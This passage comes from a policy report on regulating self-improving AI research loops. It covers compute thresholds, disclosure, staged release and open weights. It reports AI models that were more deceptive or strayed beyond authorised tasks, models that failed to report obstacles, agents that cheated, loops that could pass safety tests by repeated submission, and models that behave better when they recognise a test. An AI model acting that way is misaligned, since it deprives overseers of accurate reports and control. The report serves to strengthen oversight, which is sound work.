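At $2 an hour and 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the contract would buy about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. The speed is a reasonable assumption for Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of that peak. The price is less certain because it depends on the chip, the length of the contract and how much the customer buys. At $3 an hour, the price used earlier for illustration, the contract would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations. With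 H100s, it would no longer reach the threshold if the price rose above about $5.90 an hour. With a newer chip that ran at 9 × 10^14 operations a second, it would still reach the threshold at $13 an hour.

Recursive could probably afford to train a model past the 10^26-operation threshold, but only by spending much of its contract on that one model. At $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $208 million, half the contract's total. If Recursive spread the contract evenly over three years, the run would occupy all its rented chips for 18 months. That would defeat the purpose of a contract meant for running many experiments in parallel.

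If Recursive did it anyway, it would become a "frontier developer" but not a large one. It would have to publish basic information about any frontier model it released, report serious incidents and avoid retaliating against covered whistleblowers. The law would still not require it to publish a safety framework or to send summaries of its internal-use risks to the state. These two requirements matter most for a company whose main product so far is a system for its own use.

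SB 53 also bars frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* notes that Recursive's website describes its staff as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". The ban would apply to that statement only after Recursive started a training run large enough to make it a frontier developer. Even then, "safe" is so vague that the statement would be hard to prove false, and the law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

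Commercial success could eventually bring Recursive under SB 53's heavier duties, but with a delay, because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. If Recursive first earned more than $500 million in 2028, those duties would start in January 2029, provided it had also passed the compute test.

The EU's stricter duties would be easier to trigger. They have no revenue test and apply from about 10^25 training operations, which would cost about $21 million at $3 an hour, or 5% of the Amazon contract. If Recursive released such a model in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines treat a model that generates text as general-purpose from about 10^23 operations, which cost about $210,000. A small public model like Flint could therefore fall under the EU's basic rules while the far more powerful system that helped build it stayed outside them. Flint's free release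 might exempt it from some of the paperwork, and a model that could only write code might not count as general-purpose.

### Why a compute threshold fits research loops badly

Lawmakers chose training compute because it was a convenient early sign of a model's abilities. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and for years the models trained with the most compute were usually the most capable. An automated research loop breaks the connection between training compute and ability in several ways.

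The thresholds apply to each model separately. If Recursive spent its whole contract on experiments of 2 × 10^21 operations, at about $4,200 each, it could run roughly 98,000 of them. Together they would use nearly twice as much compute as California's threshold, but each would use only one fifty-thousandth of that threshold. The loop might find a much better training method without ever training a model large enough to reach the threshold.

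Whether a model passes SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations also depends on how the company organises its self-improvement loop. The law adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. If a company keeps updating one model, the total rises with each round and may eventually pass the threshold, but if it trains each version from scratch, the count starts again. The rule therefore puts more scrutiny on companies that repeatedly retrain a single model, where hidden traits are more likely to persist, although lawmakers were probably thinking of ordinary product updates.

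Some improvements, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its own harness, involve no training. A start-up that rents a frontier lab's model could make changes like these on a far larger scale. SB 53 would apply to the lab as the model's developer, but not to the start-up that turned the model into a more capable research agent.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute threshold. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Companies working on self-improvement want to find such algorithms faster. The more they succeed, the sooner a model as capable as today's largest will fall below the threshold.

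A law could instead count all the compute a company uses for AI research in a year. Toner and colleagues expect total compute to become an important advantage if AI does most of the research, because a company with more compute can run more copies of its research system. An annual threshold of 10^26 operations would still not cover Recursive, whose contract comes to about 6.6 × 10^25 operations a year if spread over three years at $3 an hour. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover Recursive and any other company spending more than about $104 million a year on research compute at that price.

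Such a rule would have to separate AI research from serving customers, and companies would argue about where the line falls. It might also include a drug company that trains thousands of harmless small models. Adding a second condition could help, for example by covering a company only if agents also choose and run most of its experiments. California could consider this each year, because SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions annually, with the first review due by January 2027.

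### Openness and the spread of methods

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is worth taking seriously, though it also serves the company's interests. In Prime Intellect's experiments, agents spent days failing to match a known human record because they didn't know how people had achieved it. Detailed evidence about why one lab's research sped up could save another lab months of similar work. If the second lab had weaker safeguards, publishing the evidence could increase the risk that outsiders wanted to measure.

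A company could publish much of what outsiders need without explaining how it trains its models. This includes the date on which a new model reached most of its staff, the share of research compute that agents control, and the number and type of serious incidents. Rivals would learn that a stronger model existed, which might make them hurry, but they probably assume this already because the labs say openly that they use new models before releasing them.

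Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give the government detailed information and the public a more general account. They note that the US government could collect this information voluntarily through the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or compel companies to share it under the Defense Production Act. The government would need staff who could understand the material and computers secure enough to store it. California has a weak version of this arrangement, because its emergency office receives companies' summaries but not the evidence behind them.

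Mandatory disclosure could also reduce what companies share informally. Workshop participants with government experience found frontier labs willing to talk to officials, but strict rules might put lawyers in charge of those conversations. A fixed list of required figures could go out of date. The best compromise may be to require a short list of basic facts and let outside reviewers ask for the rest. A company would then keep some freedom over its methods but couldn't hide a major change in how much research AI was doing.

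The start-ups' disclosure habits are almost the opposite of Anthropic's. Recursive published its benchmark results, and Sakana AI publishes papers and code, so others can learn from their methods. Neither has published anything about its safeguards as thorough as Anthropic's risk report. Mowshowitz puts that report at 186 pages and praises it for revealing alarming details that the company didn't have to disclose. Small companies have fewer people to write such reports, but the basic facts about a 30-person company's loop might fit on two pages.

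Disclosure also depends on the company understanding its own research. Toner and colleagues expect that automation will leave people with less time to review results and that they will understand fewer of them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* discusses the possibility that people will understand so little of the research that their oversight becomes meaningless. It criticises earlier work for recognising this danger without giving auditors a procedure that can stop a project. An auditor could start by choosing a few recent changes to the training code and asking the people who approved them to explain, without help from the AI, what each one does.

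## Releasing a system that keeps changing

AI companies normally freeze a model, test it and publish a report on it, usually called a system card or model card. But a self-improving system keeps changing after the tests, so its developer has to decide which changes are small enough to release under the old report.

Small changes can each be too small to detect and still add up to a large one. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each revision lowers that rate by 0.2 percentage points. A test with 1,000 questions can't reliably detect that drop, since chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.7 points. After 50 revisions the agent refuses only 85%, even though no version looked clearly worse than the one before. Testers would notice the decline much sooner if they compared each version with the last fully tested one.

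If a system learns from its users and each customer's agent keeps its own memory, a thousand customers will have a thousand slightly different systems, and the company will have tested none of them.

### Results, code, weights and access

A company with an automated research loop can release what the loop found, the loop's code or the weights of a model, or it can sell access to the loop.

| Release | Example | Who can then improve AI | Can the company undo it? |
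|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Outputs of Recursive's benchmark runs | Anyone training a similar model, but only with those improvements | No |
| Code of the loop | Karpathy's Autoresearch | Anyone with a capable model and some compute | No |
| Model weights | Flint | Anyone who can run the model and has a loop to put it in | No |
| Paid access to the loop | Mirendil's Lor | Customers the company accepts | Partly: it can close accounts but not recall what customers built |

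The results Recursive published in June include finished improvements. One of these, a richer short-term memory for small language models, produced one of the biggest gains on the NanoChat task. A rival can copy that improvement without getting the system that found it.

Publishing the loop's code gives away more, and the code becomes more powerful when paired with better models, without any further release. Somebody who downloaded Autoresearch in March could run it with a much stronger model by December. Safety tests run at release can't cover what the code will do with models that don't exist yet.

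A model's weights are useful for research only if the model is capable enough. In Prime Intellect's experiments, weaker models made far less progress on the same task, so a small model like Flint would probably be a poor researcher. But people can use it without an account, and no company can monitor them or cut them off.

Mirendil chose to sell access to Lor, its research platform, which runs hundreds of agents that write code and carry out experiments for days at a time. Mirendil (2026) announced in November that it had raised another $1 billion and that Lor was in private beta. EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026) describes the beta as invitation-only.

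As a demonstration, one Mirendil researcher and a group of agents pretrained a coding model in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that the researcher decided which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Customers without the researcher's expertise may get worse results. At the $3 an hour and chip speed assumed earlier, $10 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the EU's stricter threshold and a twentieth of California's. A customer could therefore build a similar model without reaching either threshold.

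Selling access lets Mirendil refuse customers, limit their compute and watch for misuse. It also means one faulty update to Lor could affect every customer's models at once.

Companies can also release a variant of the model they use themselves and keep the original private. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes one such release, an open-weight, general-purpose variant of the model behind the company's chip-design platform. Ripple scored 80.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 64.5% for the latest version of Flint.

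### Flint and its model card

Recursive released Flint on 21 October 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permanently allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, even commercially. The model has 40 billion parameters (individual weights) but uses only 2.5 billion for each piece of text. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, and the model uses only six of them at a time. This makes it fast enough to run on a laptop.

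Recursive says the Eureka Machine, its automated research system, began with a 35-billion-parameter design that used 3 billion parameters at a time. It tried other arrangements and chose the one it projected to give the best combination of speed and coding ability. After training, it looked for ways to store the weights with fewer bits. It compressed the output layer to four bits per weight, which developers usually avoid, and recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the compressed model to match the original.

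The final compressed version of Flint scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit model. Socher says the compression made Flint 71% smaller (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*).

The six benchmarks behind Flint's headline score measure coding and instruction following, but not whether Flint refuses harmful requests or stays within its permissions. Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026), a Japanese summary of the model card for an updated version, lists more performance scores but no safety tests. It also repeats warnings to check the code Flint writes and to limit what its tools can do.

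Recursive may have run safety tests without publishing them, and a coding model that runs on a laptop probably adds little danger when stronger open models are available. Still, a company that promises safe superintelligence could have used a low-risk first model to show how it tests for safety.

*Inkling-NVFP4*, from another AI company, Thinking Machines, shows what such a report can cover. The company tested its much larger open model, Inkling, for help with cyber attacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also tested versions with refusals suppressed, to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. After further tests for deception and sabotage, the company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

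Testing open-weight models without their refusals matters because other people will remove those refusals. About a week after Flint's release, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed several "uncensored" versions of other companies' models. One, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.8, had 1.7 million downloads. But comparing each model only with those already available has the same weakness as comparing each revision with the previous one. If every release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase has no limit.

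The same page showed about 14,000 downloads of Recursive's own copy of Flint and 178,000 of a copy converted by another group, Unsloth. If Recursive found a serious fault and deleted its files, most of the downloaded copies would be unaffected.

Flint 1.1 was available by early December. In tests with six coding harnesses, it solved an average of 92.0% of tasks, compared with 81.6% for the original. With simulated four-bit weights, the scores fell to 90.8% and 78.2%. Local Model Watch reports that the model card advises users to test the exact combination of precision and software they plan to use. The same advice applies to safety testing, because a test of the 16-bit weights doesn't cover a compressed copy running in someone else's harness.

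### Models that labs held back in 2026

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organisations used it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore gave defenders about two months' head start.

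OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

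A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. Releasing a model that is better overall but worse in some respects can be reasonable. A company that decides beforehand how much worse each score may get is less likely to excuse a decline in a model it wants to sell.

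When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, it also announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Tying the pause to a condition instead of a date makes sense because nobody knows when the filters will be good enough, but Anthropic itself decides whether they are.

A company can hold a model back from customers and still use it to help build the next one. Anthropic was already testing Mythos Preview on its own training code in the month it restricted the model. A self-improving system is first released inside the company, when a new version takes over the research, so release rules should apply from then on.

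### A release rule for self-modifying systems

A company can let its system keep changing in development and release only frozen, numbered versions. Customers and the company's own research agents would then use each version unchanged until the next release. Each version number has to cover everything that affects behaviour, including the weights, their precision, the prompts, the tools and any saved memory. The company can publish a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, so users can check whether they have the version it tested. If a customer's agent learns during use, the company should either reset the agent's memory with each release or treat the new memories as a change that may need testing.

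The company also has to state in advance what may change without new tests. For example:

| Change | Requirement before release |
|---|---|
| Faster code with identical output | An automatic check that the output is identical |
| Bug fixes and small edits to prompts | A short safety test; full tests after 50 such changes or 30 days |
| New memory, tools or weight compression | Full safety tests of the complete system |
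| New weights or permissions, or changes to the tests or limits | Full tests, new tests from people outside the project, and a return to the first stage of access |

Agents must not be able to edit these limits or decide which row a change belongs in. Urgent security repairs need an exception, because waiting for a full test could leave users exposed. The company can test those repairs immediately after releasing them.

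The size of each test depends on how small a decline the company wants to catch. Suppose refusals fall from 95% to 93%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company needs about 1,700 questions for each version.

A loop could still pass this test by trying repeatedly. If it submits five versions with that decline and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. After a failure, a person should find the cause before the loop tries again, and the next test should include new questions.

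The company also needs a way to restore the previous version, and it should practise doing so, because old software may not work with new data or tools. If version 12 is faulty and has already done research, the company also has to find the code, training data and models that version 12 helped produce. Otherwise it might return to version 11 and then train version 13 on version 12's data. The company therefore needs to record which version made each output.

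Users of open weights can return to an earlier version on their own if they have kept the old files, but customers of a hosted model depend on the company to keep that version running.

Finally, the company should widen access in stages, starting with the easiest to reverse. A new version could begin in an isolated environment, then move to the company's research agents, then to vetted outside testers, and then to paying customers. Publishing the weights would come last, if at all.

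Moving to the next stage should depend on evidence as well as time. A version that completes 1,000 monitored tasks without a serious incident could plausibly still have a true incident rate as high as 0.3%. At 10,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean 30 serious incidents daily. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period gives testers time but sets no minimum amount of evidence for them to collect.

These rules would delay useful improvements, especially for a start-up whose system changes every day. A company could reduce the delay by combining many changes into one release, but it would then be harder to tell which change caused a problem.

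### Lessons from medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to approve some software changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before making a significant change to a medical device. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

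In its 2024 guidance on AI software, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes they plan, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The company could release the update only if the software still met accuracy standards set in advance. Using the same software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan.

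AI companies could borrow the practice of setting limits and pass marks before seeing the results. They would have more trouble than makers of medical software in describing the changes in advance, because a description like "the agent may improve its own code" is far too broad for an FDA plan. Medical software has a defined purpose, while people use a general model for almost anything, and a research loop is supposed to find improvements that nobody planned.

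Stroke-detection software is also easier to test, because doctors can often find out later whether a patient had a stroke. Nobody has an equally reliable way to find out whether a model has hidden goals, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Stroke-detection software doesn't usually design its own retraining or write the tests it must pass, as a self-improving model might.

The regulator makes the biggest difference. The FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale, can inspect the manufacturer and can order a recall in serious cases, whereas an AI company that writes its own plan can also rewrite it. Even a strong regulator couldn't recall every copy of an open model. And change control plans cover products on the market, but a self-improving system can cause harm during research.

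### The case for openness

Lichtenberg reports that Socher hopes Flint's release "will dispel some fears" because people can see the model. Other arguments for openness are stronger. Researchers were able to compare how hidden traits pass between Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models because the models' developers had published the weights. Users of open models can also keep private data on their own computers, and can keep using the models if the developer goes out of business.

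Openness could also spread the ability to improve AI beyond a few large labs. Mirendil wants to put frontier AI research "within reach of every scientist and engineer". It could do some of this through its hosted platform without publishing the loop's code, but it would still decide who gets access and on what terms.

People who download Flint can't see the Eureka Machine, which weakens Socher's argument. They can't tell from the weights how often its agents cheated, which changes people rejected or what the system may alter without permission. Recursive could publish those records without releasing another model. It could also let outside researchers test the loop on Recursive's computers, where they could see directly how it works and Recursive could still end their access.

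For a model like Flint, the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the risks. The case for releasing the code of a loop that can help build frontier models is much weaker, because each stronger model would make every existing copy of the code more capable, including copies whose users have removed the safeguards.
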